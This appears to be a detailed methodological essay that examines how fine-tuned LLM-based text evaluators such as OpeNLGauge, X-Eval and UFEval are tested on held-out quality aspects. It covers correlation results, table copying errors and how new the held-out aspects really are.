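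My guess is that some of the models checked for unsupported claims, whereas the raters had judged whether the reply used the fact. A procedure that starts by quoting faulty phrases makes this more likely, because a reply that ignores the fact contains no faulty phrase to quote. The fine-tuned model had also learned aspects such as faithfulness and factuality in other tasks, where they always concerned whether claims were supported. If it applied that meaning to groundedness, the 0.485 partly reflects a difference in definitions and may understate how well the model detects unsupported claims.

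The error lists could help answer this, by showing whether the model marks the omission when a reply ignores the fact. However, the lists are not fully reliable. Kartáč and colleagues had five experts check them on reports of basketball games, a domain absent from the training data. Of the errors that the fine-tuned model listed, 72% pointed to a passage that was faulty, but only 39% came with a correct explanation. The ensemble scored 83% and 63%. The smaller, fine-tuned model seems to have learned to locate errors better than to explain them.

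Even a correct explanation may have little to do with an evaluator's score. Terentowicz (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, altered evaluators' explanations in controlled ways and observed how the final score changed. The explanations from several popular evaluators did not consistently match their scores.

The gain of 0.111 also needs some caution. Besides teaching a model about aspects, fine-tuning teaches it to follow the format and use the whole scale, and either would help on an unseen aspect. The QAGS results hint at this. The backbone's average Spearman and Kendall correlations are nearly equal (0.236 and 0.219), which usually happens when an evaluator gives only a few different scores. The fine-tuned model's correlations are further apart (0.651 and 0.554), as one would expect if it spreads its scores more widely. Some of the improvement on groundedness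 could therefore have come from training on any aspect, even one as remote as the surprise of a story's ending.

### The developers' own conclusion

Kartáč and colleagues call the groundedness result "a large improvement" and the most important part of the Topical-Chat test. In the abstract of the published version, they write of "confirmed generalizability to unseen tasks, domains and aspects".

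Groundedness improved by 30%, from 0.374 to 0.485, the smallest gain of the four aspects. This is hard to see from the reported average improvement for Topical-Chat, "almost 25" points, which combines groundedness with three aspects that gained much more. "Confirmed" seems too strong when the model closed a third of the gap to its teacher on the held-out aspect. Training on other aspects seems to have helped somewhat with groundedness, but much less than it helped with those aspects.

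They also write that on groundedness the fine-tuned model had a higher Pearson correlation than every other fine-tuned evaluator based on a large language model except Themis. But their table gives X-Eval 0.734, well above the fine-tuned model's 0.485. The model did beat several others, including Prometheus (0.437) and Auto-J (0.339). They may have left out X-Eval because its backbone has fewer than a billion parameters, but that would probably matter little to a reader choosing an evaluator.

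In the same table, GPT-4, prompted with no training for the task, reached 0.810 for this kind of groundedness score, and Llama 3.1 Nemotron, which anyone can download, reached 0.781. Both are old models now. The fine-tuned evaluator is far cheaper to run than either, but much less accurate on this aspect.

### Baseline figures in the wrong columns

Comparisons with older metrics have a more mundane problem, because several rows in the Topical-Chat table from Kartáč and colleagues contain exactly the same numbers as the table Zhong and colleagues published three years earlier, but under different aspects. Here are the Pearson correlations for USR and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer.

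| Metric and table | Groundedness | Coherence | Engagingness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, UniEval table | 0.310 | 0.193 | 0.295 | 0.176 |
| ROUGE-L, OpeNLGauge table | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.295 | 0.310 |
| USR, UniEval table | 0.222 | 0.416 | 0.456 | 0.337 |
| USR, OpeNLGauge table | 0.416 | 0.337 | 0.456 | 0.222 |

Only the engagingness figures match. The coherence figures now appear under groundedness, the naturalness figures under coherence, and the groundedness figures under naturalness. The same pattern holds for three other older metrics, BLEU-4, METEOR and BERTScore.

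The mistake is almost certainly in the later table. Zhong and colleagues write that word-overlap metrics do relatively well on engagingness and groundedness, which fits their own columns but not the rearranged ones. The two papers' results for SummEval, a standard set of rated news summaries, also suggest that the later table is wrong. ROUGE-1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.326 with relevance in the earlier paper, but the later one lists the same figure under fluency. UniEval's row, however, is under the correct aspects in both. The later table therefore mixes rows in two column orders, which looks like a copying error, either by Kartáč and colleagues or in a source they copied from.

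The averages across aspects are unaffected, but claims about single aspects can change a lot. In the OpeNLGauge table, the fine-tuned model beats USR on groundedness by 0.069 (Pearson). With the figure from Zhong and colleagues, the lead is 0.263. For Spearman correlations, the correction shrinks the lead from 0.161 to 0.091.

UniEval's row for Topical-Chat is more puzzling, because no rearrangement makes it match the original. Its Spearman correlation for groundedness is 0.455 in the later table and 0.575 in the earlier one. The fine-tuned OpeNLGauge, at 0.538, is ahead of UniEval by one table and behind it by the other. (UniEval had training on groundedness, so it ought to be ahead.)

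The gains and gaps calculated above compare only the backbone, the fine-tuned model and the ensemble, all of which Kartáč and colleagues ran themselves, so they don't use any of the copied rows. Anyone reusing the older metrics' figures would do better to take them from the papers where they first appeared, and to check whether the published version of the OpeNLGauge paper has corrected them.

### Text simplification

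Kartáč and colleagues also tested OpeNLGauge on text simplification (rewriting a text in easier language). The training data did not include this task or two of its three aspects, meaning preservation (whether the rewritten text still means the same) and simplicity. The third aspect, fluency, was included in training for several other tasks. The figures are again Pearson correlations, on the Wiki-DA dataset.

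| Aspect | Backbone | Fine-tuned | Ensemble | Gain over backbone | Gap to ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.373 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.428 | 0.039 |
| Meaning preservation (held out) | 0.528 | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.323 | 0.013 |
| Simplicity (held out) | 0.313 | 0.716 | 0.770 | 0.403 | 0.054 |

Here the fine-tuned model did about as well on the held-out aspects as on fluency, the aspect it was trained on. It closed 96% of the gap to the ensemble on meaning preservation and 88% on simplicity, compared with 92% on fluency. Its average (0.789) was also higher than that of LENS (0.737), a metric built specifically for simplification. This lead comes entirely from meaning preservation, where LENS reached only 0.662. LENS was slightly ahead on fluency and simplicity.

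Taken alone, this is much better evidence for the developers' conclusion than the groundedness result, because a new task with two new aspects should be harder than a new dialogue dataset with one. But "meaning preservation" is close to consistency and coverage, which the model had already learned for summaries, and the model's definitions of fluency already included being "easy to understand".

The ratings may also be easy to predict without separating the aspects. BERTScore measures only how similar a text is to a reference, so it gives the same score for every aspect. On Wiki-DA, that score correlates with human ratings at 0.636 for fluency, 0.682 for meaning preservation and 0.614 for simplicity. The three sets of ratings probably rise and fall together, as they would if some of the systems produced generally poor rewrites. An evaluator that measures overall quality well could then predict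 the simplicity ratings well without distinguishing simplicity from the other aspects.

A general sense of quality is less useful on Topical-Chat. TIGERScore, which also cannot be told which aspect to judge, correlates at 0.455 with naturalness there but at only 0.137 with groundedness. A general sense of quality helps little with an aspect like groundedness, so the evaluator has to rely on the definition, and most of OpeNLGauge's shortfall against the ensemble arose here.

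## Tests that hold out many aspects and tasks

Holding out many aspects makes a test's result depend less on which aspects are chosen. OpeNLGauge closed a third of the gap to its teacher models on groundedness but nearly all of it on meaning preservation, so its developers would have reached very different conclusions if they had held out only one or only the other. X-Eval held out 13 aspects in 2023, and UFEval, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, held out 27.

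### How X-Eval learns from related aspects

Liu and colleagues trained X-Eval on six aspects of summaries (accuracy, coherence, coverage, consistency, fluency and relevance) and eight of dialogue (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance again, plus diversity, engagingness, groundedness and naturalness). Because groundedness was a training aspect, X-Eval's high score for it on Topical-Chat is not evidence of how well it handles unseen aspects. Of the 13 held-out aspects, six describe whole conversations, five describe single replies and two describe data-to-text output. No dataset appears in both training and test.

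Human raters supplied only part of the training labels. Six of the 14 aspects appear only in artificial examples from UniEval, with 15,000 for each aspect. The counts by aspect add up to 160,602 examples, which is 105,000 more than the published total of 55,602. Either the published total omits seven sets of 15,000 artificial examples, or those examples were not used in training.

Training has two stages. The first mixes the four answer formats and includes a definition of the aspect in each prompt. The second also includes the text's ratings on the dataset's other aspects, written as sentences. For instance, a consistency rating of 0.9 out of 1 becomes "This sentence is consistent with the source." The reasoning is that aspects are related, since an unnatural reply is seldom engaging.

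A new text has no ratings, so X-Eval has to generate its own hint. It finds the aspect whose definition is most similar to that of the target aspect and answers a yes/no question about it. It then adds the answer to the prompt as a sentence and scores the target. For example, if the target is interestingness and the closest aspect is engagingness, a "Yes" becomes "The response is interesting or presents an interesting fact", which almost answers the question about interestingness.

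### Results on FED

FED, another dataset from Mehri and Eskenazi, has human ratings on eighteen aspects of dialogue. Liu and colleagues tested X-Eval on eleven of them. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings. "First stage only" leaves out both the second stage of training and the hints.

| Aspect | Backbone | First stage only | X-Eval | Prompted GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
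| Topic depth | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Likeability | 0.387 | 0.324 | 0.436 | 0.614 |
| Understandability | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.602 |
| Flexibility | 0.424 | 0.384 | 0.324 | 0.587 |
| Informativeness | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.480 | 0.510 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.417 | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.551 |
| **Average, whole conversations** | 0.395 | 0.445 | 0.485 | 0.573 |
| Interestingness | 0.250 | 0.372 | 0.421 | 0.506 |
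| Specificity | 0.175 | 0.282 | 0.370 | 0.368 |
| Correctness | 0.296 | 0.418 | 0.492 | 0.522 |
| Semantic appropriateness | 0.289 | 0.329 | 0.376 | 0.443 |
| Understandability | 0.225 | 0.311 | 0.332 | 0.438 |
| **Average, single replies** | 0.247 | 0.342 | 0.398 | 0.455 |

Training improved performance on ten of the eleven aspects, and both averages rose substantially. The exception was flexibility, which is how well a system adapts to the user and to unexpected turns in the conversation. Performance on it fell from 0.424 with the original Flan-T5 to 0.324 after training. A misleading hint might explain the fall from 0.384 to 0.324, but not the earlier fall from 0.424 to 0.384, because the first-stage model used no hints.

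The second stage also had uneven effects. It produced almost all of the gain on topic depth but reversed about half of the first stage's gain on informativeness. The average improvement of 0.040 for whole conversations covers changes ranging from −0.102 to +0.195.

The abstract describes X-Eval's correlations as comparable to GPT-4's, if not higher, but X-Eval matched or beat GPT-4 on only two of the eleven unseen aspects, in one case by 0.002. Still, getting this close with such a small backbone was impressive in 2023.

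### Data-to-text and the ablations

X-Eval was not trained on data-to-text, so the restaurant and hotel descriptions that Zhong and colleagues had used for UniEval were a new task for it. Its average correlation there was 0.303, compared with 0.225 for its backbone, 0.282 for UniEval and 0.269 for prompted GPT-4. All four correlations are low. X-Eval's gain over the backbone was about 0.10 on naturalness, which it had been trained to judge in dialogue, and 0.06 on informativeness, which was not in its training.

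Liu and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of the method to see which mattered. When they trained on yes/no questions without definitions of the aspects, the average was 0.300 for single replies and 0.399 for whole conversations, the latter hardly better than the backbone's 0.395. The instructions and definitions therefore seem to matter a lot for unseen aspects. Interestingness was an exception, scoring higher without definitions (0.477) than with the full X-Eval (0.421).

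Varied answer formats also helped. Without the second stage, X-Eval averaged 0.436 over all the test sets, and removing any one format lowered this to between 0.392 and 0.411. Scoring examples mattered most, even though X-Eval answers yes/no questions at test time.

X-Eval's own hints had little effect. On Topical-Chat, where all the tested aspects were ones it had trained on, X-Eval averaged 0.605 with its own hints and 0.600 without any. Hints based on the human ratings raised the average to 0.664, and random hints lowered it to 0.564. The model clearly uses the hints, but the ones it produces mostly contain what it could already have worked out from the text.

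The published comparison overstates the benefit of choosing hints by similarity. Over Topical-Chat and FED's single replies, choosing by similarity from all aspects averages 0.502, and choosing at random averages 0.475. However, the first average weights the two datasets equally, while the others weight all nine aspects equally. With equal weight for each aspect, the 0.502 falls to 0.490, which is 0.015 above random choice. Choosing only from trained aspects gives 0.489, so there is practically no benefit in a wider choice.

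A larger backbone, the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, did not help overall either. The average over five test sets fell from 0.454 to 0.416, although data-to-text improved slightly. The LLaMA version used a training method that needs fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small number of added weights, so the models differed in more than size.

### UFEval's tree of aspects

In *UFEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test that covers images as well as text. The conference version is titled *FRABench and UFEval*, after the dataset and the evaluator. They arranged 112 aspects in a tree with "overall" at the root. One branch holds universal aspects, such as fluency, which apply to many kinds of output, and the other holds task-specific aspects, such as how appealing a title is.

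The dataset, FRABench, has 60,400 pairs of responses from 28 sub-tasks. Each label records which response in a pair is better on one aspect, or that they tie. Hong and colleagues randomly chose 18 sub-tasks for training and held out the other ten. Five of the held-out sub-tasks involve text: writing questions, writing titles, extracting keywords, analysing data and translating. The ten sub-tasks add 27 aspects not seen in training, 11 of them for text. The researchers also checked that these new aspects share little wording with the training aspects.

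UFEval is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text. On the 11 unseen text aspects, UFEval agreed with human annotators on 78.3% of pairs, compared with 49.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B itself, 58.8% for Themis and 83.2% for GPT-4o.

The comparison with the backbone exaggerates what UFEval learned about aspects. Hong and colleagues also ran each evaluator twice on every pair, swapping the order of the responses. On the held-out text sub-tasks, the backbone gave the same verdict both times for only 24.5% of pairs, whereas random guessing among three answers would match about a third of the time. UFEval was consistent on 78.9%. Much of its 29-point gain over the backbone may therefore come from simply learning to compare two texts. The prompted 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, which could already compare texts, scored 77.3%, one point below UFEval.

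### Separating new tasks from new aspects

All the unseen aspects belong to unseen sub-tasks, so testing on them changes both the aspect and the sub-task. To separate the two effects, Hong and colleagues also tested trained universal aspects on the held-out sub-tasks. Here is the percentage agreement with human annotators for text.

| Sub-tasks | Aspects | Backbone | UFEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
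| Trained | Universal, trained | 48.6 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| Trained | Task-specific, trained | 46.7 | 84.1 | 79.5 |
| Held out | Universal, trained | 50.9 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Held out | Task-specific, held out | 49.1 | 78.3 | 83.2 |

In the last two rows, UFEval scored 79.0 on trained aspects and 78.3 on held-out ones. This small gap may understate the effect of a new aspect, because the comparison is between universal aspects and task-specific ones, and UFEval was much better at the task-specific ones in training.

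GPT-4o had no fine-tuning on FRABench, so its scores roughly indicate how hard each group of pairs is. On universal aspects, UFEval went from 0.3 points behind GPT-4o to 5.0 points behind when the sub-tasks were new, a relative loss of 4.7 points. On task-specific aspects, where both the sub-tasks and the aspects were new, UFEval went from 4.6 points ahead to 4.9 points behind, a loss of 9.5. By this estimate, the new sub-tasks explain about half of the second loss, and the new aspects could explain the rest. The estimate is rough because, judging by the percentages, each unseen text aspect appears to have only about forty human-labelled pairs.

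The "trained" group also includes two text aspects, cultural bias and tense consistency, that do not appear in the list of training aspects.

### GPT-4o as teacher and examiner

All of the text labels in the training data came from GPT-4o, as did most of the labels for images. GPT-4o also labelled the larger of the two held-out test sets, with 24,400 labels, while people labelled a sample of about 6,000. Agreement with GPT-4o's labels measures how well UFEval has copied its teacher, mistakes included. The choice of labels makes a large difference for the held-out text sub-tasks:

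| Evaluator | Trained aspects, GPT-4o labels | Trained aspects, human labels | Held-out aspects, GPT-4o labels | Held-out aspects, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFEval | 81.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 74.6 | 83.0 | 84.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 70.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

On trained aspects, UFEval leads Claude 3.5 by 7.1 points when scored against GPT-4o's labels but trails it by 4.0 when scored against human labels. UFEval seems to have learned GPT-4o's particular way of judging those aspects. The effect is smaller on held-out aspects, as expected, because UFEval wasn't trained on GPT-4o's judgements of them. There, UFEval trails Claude 3.5 on both sets of labels, but its lead over the larger Qwen model still shrinks from 6.7 points with GPT-4o's labels to 1.0 with human labels.

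GPT-4o's labels are not entirely stable either. The detailed results include scores for GPT-4o against its own labels, presumably from a second run, and it matches them only 87% of the time on the unseen text aspects. UFEval's 83.0 is therefore close to the highest score to expect on that test. For the human labels, Hong and colleagues report agreement scores of 84.0, 81.2 and 78.2 for the three annotators, so 78.3 is not far from human agreement.

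### The identical columns

In the main results for human labels, every evaluator has the same figures for trained aspects as for held-out aspects, both in image understanding and in outputs that mix text and images. The results by aspect show that these figures are the averages for the held-out aspects, which someone evidently copied into the columns for trained aspects.

Recalculating the missing averages from the individual aspects gives the figures marked with an asterisk.

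| Task | UFEval, trained aspects | UFEval, held-out aspects | GPT-4o, trained aspects | GPT-4o, held-out aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79.0 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 83.2 |
| Image understanding | 83.0* | 80.9 | 84.2* | 82.1 |
| Image generation | 62.1 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| Mixed text and images | 80.5* | 90.6 | 77.1* | 93.1 |

The correction matters most for mixed outputs. UFEval scored ten points higher there on the four held-out aspects than on the trained ones, but the same difference for GPT-4o was sixteen points. The held-out aspects are easier to agree on than the trained ones, which include whether a character looks the same from one picture to the next, so UFEval's higher score on them isn't a sign of remarkable generalisation.

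Even the corrected averages are approximate. For semantic consistency, one of the trained aspects, each evaluator's score against human labels is identical to its score against GPT-4o's labels, which looks like another copying error.

Hong and colleagues report overall agreement with people of 83.2% on held-out aspects, but this is the average of three tasks and leaves out image generation, UFEval's weakest. Including it lowers the average to 79.0%.

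### Withholding rubrics in 2026

Having people rate every text on every aspect separates new texts from new aspects more cleanly. *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) does this for essay scoring, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the evaluator. It uses 500 essays by school students, each with human scores from 0 to 4 on each of six rubrics (written scoring guides) for critical thinking. The researchers could therefore withhold rubrics alone, or rubrics and essays together.

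They report accuracy and macro F1. For each score level, let P be the share of the model's assignments to that level that are correct, and R the share of essays at that level that the model identifies. The F1 for that level is 2PR/(P + R). Macro F1 is the average of these values over all levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.372 | 0.222 |
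| Fine-tuned, new rubrics and new essays | 0.399 | 0.353 |
| Fine-tuned, new rubrics only | 0.470 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.492 | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.532 | 0.450 |

When both the aspect and the task were new, fine-tuning raised macro F1 by 0.131 but accuracy by only 0.027. The model probably learned to use score levels it had underused, more than it learned to judge essays better.

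Accuracy rose by another 0.071 when the training data included the test essays with their scores on *other* rubrics. The model still had no labels for the target rubric, so it must have benefited from learning how good each essay was in other respects. When a test keeps the training texts and changes only the aspect, some of the apparent generalisation can therefore come from memorising which texts are good.

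Kumar and colleagues trained the model to rate six general traits, such as how clearly an essay states its main point, as well as the rubric score. This raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.403 when both the essays and the rubrics were new, but lowered it slightly, from 0.431 to 0.415, when only the rubrics were new. They chose traits that recur across the dataset's rubrics, so the training may have included some information about the held-out rubrics.

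Similar tests exist for reward models, which score responses to train another model. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model meant to follow unseen principles written in ordinary language, and a benchmark for testing this. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which has 487 examples with human judgements on criteria such as "contains repetitions". None of these examples came from the training set, but the criteria are not necessarily new, since the principles in the *RLBFF* data include "avoidance of repetition". Kumar and colleagues' design gives better evidence about new criteria because they withheld the rubrics themselves.

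### What a single held-out aspect would miss

X-Eval improves on its backbone by an average of 0.118 across the eleven FED aspects, with a standard deviation of 0.091. It gains 0.206 on topic depth but loses 0.100 on flexibility. A developer who had held out only one of these two aspects could not have known that the result was unusual.

The choice of aspect can also change which evaluator looks better. UniEval beat X-Eval on interestingness (0.435 to 0.421) and specificity (0.381 to 0.370), but on the other three aspects of single replies it scored 0.051 to 0.125, while X-Eval scored 0.332 to 0.492. UniEval had learned engagingness, which is close to interestingness. If interestingness had been the only held-out aspect, UniEval would have looked like the better generaliser.

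Results for many aspects can also reveal specific weaknesses. UFEval is only five points behind GPT-4o on the unseen text aspects overall, but it is 20 points behind on precision (72.5% to 92.5%), which measures whether the results of a data analysis are correct. Even Themis scored higher on precision, at 77.5%. With around forty pairs, a 20-point gap is about eight pairs, so it may be partly luck. But it is plausible that a small model can learn to recognise an appealing title more easily than to check calculations.

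Testing on several aspects also lets researchers check whether an evaluator distinguishes between them, which they cannot do with a single-aspect test. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) warns that judging several aspects may "effectively collapse into a single overall score". It proposes CorrGap, a measure of how strongly a judge's score for one aspect depends on the text's quality in others.

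The FED results suggest that the problem is real. DynaEval, an older metric that gives each conversation a single score, averaged 0.416 on the six aspects of whole conversations, which is better than X-Eval's backbone and not far below X-Eval's 0.485. On flexibility, DynaEval beat X-Eval by 0.383 to 0.324. The difference was larger for single replies, where DynaEval averaged 0.263 and X-Eval 0.398, so X-Eval's scores there must reflect more than the general quality that DynaEval measures. Hong and colleagues include no comparable baseline, such as choosing the better response overall and giving that answer for every aspect. Without one, it is hard to know how much of UFEval's success on 27 aspects comes from a single judgement of overall quality.

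## How held-out aspects are chosen and how new they are

Most developers start from a dataset that people have already rated and hold out whichever of its aspects are missing from their training data. Zhong and colleagues tested UniEval on understandability because it was the only specific aspect in the Topical-Chat ratings that the model had not learned, although they introduce the test with the example of users who want a new quality scored. Kartáč and colleagues likewise treat groundedness as unseen because their training data lack it.

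Developers often choose training aspects with the test sets in view, and this choice determines which aspects are left to test as unseen. Kartáč and colleagues took their six training aspects for stories from HANNA, a set of 1,056 rated stories on which they later tested OpeNLGauge. Their training aspects for summaries include all four that SummEval covers. If they had also included all of Topical-Chat's aspects in training, they would have had no unseen dialogue aspect to report.

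### Splits by hand and by lot

Liu and colleagues trained X-Eval on 14 aspects and held out 13. A fixed split like this yields many more held-out aspects, but it doesn't control how different they are from the trained ones. In X-Eval's definitions, an engaging reply (trained) "fosters continued interaction", and an interesting reply (held out) creates "a desire to continue the conversation". Inquisitiveness (how well a system asks questions) has no close counterpart in training. Naturalness counts as unseen in data-to-text, although X-Eval was trained on it in dialogue. An average over the 13 held-out aspects weights them equally, however similar they are to the trained ones.

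Random selection at least stops developers from picking aspects that suit their evaluator. But for UFEval, Hong and colleagues randomly selected sub-tasks rather than aspects, and many qualities matter in several sub-tasks. If a quality matters in three of the 28 sub-tasks and ten are held out by a simple random draw, the chance that all three are held out is (10 × 9 × 8)/(28 × 27 × 26), or about 4%. In all other draws, the evaluator learns the quality from at least one sub-task in training.

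UFEval uses the names coverage, relevance and engagingness for both trained and held-out aspects. Hong and colleagues mark some repeated names with symbols because the definitions differ, but they differ mostly in the kind of text they apply to. For example, a summary has good coverage if it omits no essential point of the source, and a title has good coverage if it captures the source's essential information. Here are all 11 held-out text aspects, each beside the trained aspect that seems closest in meaning.

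| Held-out aspect | Closest trained aspect |
|---|---|
| Coverage (titles), representation (keywords), thoroughness (translations) | Coverage (summaries) |
| Engagingness (questions), appeal (titles) | Engagingness (creative writing) |
| Relevance (keywords), suitability (titles) | Relevance (functional writing) |
| Precision (data analysis), translation fidelity | Accuracy (general conversation) |
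| Format (data analysis) | Layout (summaries) |
| Difficulty (questions) | Vocabulary complexity (answers about images) |

The matches for translation fidelity and difficulty are loose, but the other nine are close. The definition of representation even uses the word "coverage". UFEval's result on these aspects therefore mostly describes familiar qualities in unfamiliar tasks. The result is still useful, since a user's new aspect will often resemble an old one.

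However, training on a similar aspect does not guarantee a good score on a held-out one. UFEval did much worse than GPT-4o on precision, even though precision means much the same as accuracy.

### The same aspect under different labels

Whether an aspect is unseen depends on the evaluator, and the three evaluators below have no shared list of unseen aspects.

| Aspect | UniEval | X-Eval | OpeNLGauge |
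|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (dialogue) | Trained | Trained | Held out |
| Understandability (dialogue) | Held out | Held out | Trained |
| Interestingness (dialogue) | Held out | Held out | Trained |
| Naturalness (data-to-text) | Held out | Held out | Trained |

Results tables usually put such evaluators in the same column, although Liu and colleagues list 15,000 training examples for groundedness for X-Eval, and OpeNLGauge had none. Liu and colleagues also defined groundedness almost exactly as the Topical-Chat raters' instructions did, by whether the response "uses the fact well". For OpeNLGauge, Kartáč and colleagues print the definitions of the training aspects but not the definition they used for groundedness.

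X-Eval's label is also slightly doubtful, because the published size of its training set is too small to include these examples as well. If Liu and colleagues left them out of training, X-Eval's groundedness result would be a held-out result. However, the published size is more likely to be wrong, because they class groundedness as seen.

### What was new to OpeNLGauge

Checking how new a held-out aspect is starts with the definitions of the trained aspects. The table paraphrases the definitions from Kartáč and colleagues that involve comparing a text with its source. The last row gives the question that the Topical-Chat raters answered.

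| Aspect | Text | What a good text does |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Summary | States only facts that the source supports |
| Accuracy | Summary | Matches the source's facts, adds nothing and does not mislead |
| Faithfulness | Data-to-text | Gives only information that the data support |
| Correctness | Data-to-text | Makes correct statements, judged by the data |
| Factuality | Answer about a story | Says what the story's summary supports |
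| Faithfulness | Answer about a table | Gives information that the input supports |
| Correctness | Answer to a question | Is correct, judged by the input |
| Coverage | Summary | Includes the source's important information |
| Coverage | Data-to-text | Describes all the information in the data |
| Informativeness | Data-to-text | Gives much of the information in the data, or useful findings from it |
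| Groundedness (held out) | Chat reply | Uses the supplied fact well |

Seven of the trained aspects concern support or correctness, so the model was trained extensively to judge support, across three tasks. If groundedness meant support, only its name and the kind of text would be new.

The Topical-Chat raters, however, judged a reply's use of knowledge. The nearest trained aspects to this are coverage and informativeness, which concern how much of the source a text includes. They are a looser match, because a chat reply can use one fact well without covering everything its writer knew.

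The Topical-Chat conversations also resemble some of the training data. One of the three sources of training dialogues is Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person plays an expert with access to Wikipedia passages and the other a curious learner, across 1,365 topics. Kartáč and colleagues cut each dialogue at a random point and either replaced the last turn with a system's reply or kept the human one. Topical-Chat comes from a different source, so "out-of-domain" is accurate, but both datasets contain open-ended chat between people with reading material.

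The fine-tuned model's prompt has an optional slot for background knowledge, and Kartáč and colleagues do not report whether they filled it with the Wikipedia passages during training. If they did, the model had already seen replies alongside the knowledge they drew on, although it was asked about other aspects, such as coherence. If they left it empty, the groundedness test may have been the first time the model had to compare a chat reply with a supplied fact. How new the test was depends on this at least as much as on the name of the aspect.

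The model had already judged support in other tasks and chat replies on other aspects. The test combined the two by requiring it to judge a chat reply against a fact. This is a fair test of whether an evaluator can recombine what it has learned, but it gives only weak evidence about whether the evaluator can learn an unfamiliar quality from a definition.

A complete audit would need the full list of aspects, but the published definitions cover only 37, while the counts for each task add up to 39. One dialogue aspect and one question-answering aspect are missing.

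### Why train on overlapping aspects?

Kartáč and colleagues deliberately chose overlapping training aspects to make the evaluator "robust to small variations in aspect definitions" and to help it generalise to new aspects. For example, they include both accuracy and consistency, which they call "largely synonymous". They also include grammaticality alongside fluency, which already covers grammar, so that the model learns to distinguish a broad aspect from a narrower one within it.

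Training on several definitions of the same aspect is a sensible way to build an evaluator. Users rarely phrase a definition exactly as a developer did, and a model trained on several definitions of faithfulness should handle another one better. But the more definitions the training data contain, the more likely a new one is to be a variation on one of them, which makes unseen aspects harder to find. A developer could keep adding near-synonyms to the training data, hold out one more, and report better generalisation each time. Success would then show that the evaluator can handle new wording, which matters to users but is much easier than scoring a new quality.

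### What the backbone had already practised

Looking only at the evaluator's own training data overlooks what the backbone learned earlier. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-T5, X-Eval's backbone, on the Topical-Chat ratings before any evaluator training and found these Spearman correlations:

| Aspect | Flan-T5 | X-Eval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.436 | 0.728 | 0.292 |
| Engagingness | 0.298 | 0.593 | 0.295 |
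| Coherence | 0.073 | 0.622 | 0.549 |
| Naturalness | 0.051 | 0.478 | 0.427 |

Flan-T5 could barely judge naturalness, but it was already moderately good at groundedness. The aspect X-Eval judges best also gained the least from training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 did well because its makers had fine-tuned it on related tasks such as natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a second text follows from a first. Judging a reply against the supplied fact resembles this task, with the fact as the first text and the reply as the second.

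Inference may suit these ratings better than a strict check for unsupported claims. Of the four earlier replies to the fact that an octopus has three hearts, only the one that states the fact follows from it. The bland reply about a fun day out, the reply with two hearts and the reply that adds blue blood do not, so a perfect inference model would score the four 1, 0, 0 and 0. If raters gave the reply with two hearts a 0, their scores for using the fact would be 1, 0, 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.58, compared with zero for perfect faithfulness scores. The improvement comes from the bland reply, which makes no unsupported claim but doesn't follow from the fact.

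Still, practice at inference cannot be the whole explanation. Zhong and colleagues also trained UniEval's backbone on inference questions, and then on groundedness with the same kind of artificial examples. UniEval is about the same size as X-Eval, but its Spearman correlation on groundedness was 0.575 in Zhong and colleagues' results and 0.456 in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Flan-T5's much broader fine-tuning, or X-Eval's definitions and varied answer formats, may account for the rest.

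Before evaluator training, OpeNLGauge's backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, was also better at judging groundedness than coherence or naturalness. Groundedness may be one of the easier Topical-Chat aspects for a general model, which would make it an odd choice for testing what evaluator training adds.

A backbone's training data may also include the test data. Kartáč and colleagues criticise proprietary models because outsiders can't control for this leakage. Downloadable weights don't solve the problem unless the original training text is public too. The Topical-Chat ratings had been online for about four years when Llama 3.1 came out.

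### Measuring how near two aspects are

Judging how close two aspects are by reading their definitions is subjective, so researchers have looked for a measure they can calculate. Hong and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. The balanced version of the score is 2L/(m + n), where L is the length of that sequence and m and n are the lengths of the two texts.

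Three of OpeNLGauge's training definitions show how this can mislead:

- **Factuality:** "Extent to which the answer is supported by the summary"
- **Conciseness:** "Extent to which the answer is concise and to the point"
- **Consistency (first sentence):** "Extent to which the facts in the summary are consistent with the source text"

The definitions of factuality and conciseness have 10 and 11 words and share a sequence of seven ("extent to which the answer is … the"), so they score (2 × 7)/(10 + 11) = 0.67. The 14-word definition of consistency shares six words with that of factuality, so they score (2 × 6)/(10 + 14) = 0.50. By this measure, factuality is closer to conciseness than to consistency, even though factuality and consistency mean nearly the same thing.

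Hong and colleagues also compared randomly sampled pairs of one trained and one held-out aspect. They found mostly low similarity scores and concluded that the held-out aspects were new. Random pairs don't support this conclusion, because most scores would still be low even if every held-out aspect were an exact copy of one trained aspect. With 57 trained and 27 held-out aspects, there are 1,539 possible pairs, and only 27 of them, fewer than 2%, would be copies. The relevant figure is each held-out aspect's score with its nearest trained aspect.

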